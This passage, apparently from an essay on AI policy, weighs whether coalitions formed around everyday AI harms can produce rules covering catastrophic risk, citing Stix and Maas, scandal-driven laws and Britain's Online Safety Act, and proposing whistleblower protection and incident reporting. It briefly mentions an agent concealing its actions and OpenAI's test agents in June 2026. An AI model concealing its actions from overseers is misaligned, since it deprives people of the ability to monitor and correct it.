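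They acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can break down without warning when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It can also stop a discussion that would have led to a better policy, or turn into a vague principle, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", that commits nobody to anything. Their remedy is to agree on specific policies, for example a certification scheme with named safety tests.

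That remedy exposes them to the main objection, which is that a coalition formed around an everyday harm will choose remedies for that harm. A certification scheme has to specify its tests, and a coalition of parents' groups will choose tests of what chatbots tell children. Once the law passes, most members will have what they wanted and stop campaigning. The few who cared about catastrophe will be left with a scheme that doesn't test for it.

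Stix and Maas themselves provide some evidence for this objection. They note that scandals have driven AI policy, citing an Illinois law on AI in job interviews, a Californian law that makes bots identify themselves, and the campaign against a discriminatory British visa algorithm. Each response dealt with the abuse that had caused the scandal without giving officials any general power over AI developers.

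Britain's Online Safety Act is a partial counterexample. The death in 2017 of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen large amounts of self-harm material on social media, did much to drive the campaign for it. The act, passed in 2023, covers far more than self-harm, and ministers can extend its list of priority offences without a new act. A single tragedy can therefore lead to a broad and flexible law if its drafters want one. But the act is about what users see online, and the regulator could not use it to inspect how a company trains a model.

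The two camps can get around the objection by agreeing on tools whose scope doesn't depend on the harm. Whistleblower protection covers both an engineer who reports a flattering chatbot and one who reports an agent concealing its actions. A duty to report incidents can work the same way if legislators define an incident by what the system did, not by who got hurt. A useful test of any such proposal is whether it would have applied to OpenAI's test agents in June 2026, before they had harmed anyone outside the company. The dispute over child-safety laws suggests that a coalition that never applies this test will probably end up with rules that would not have covered those agents.
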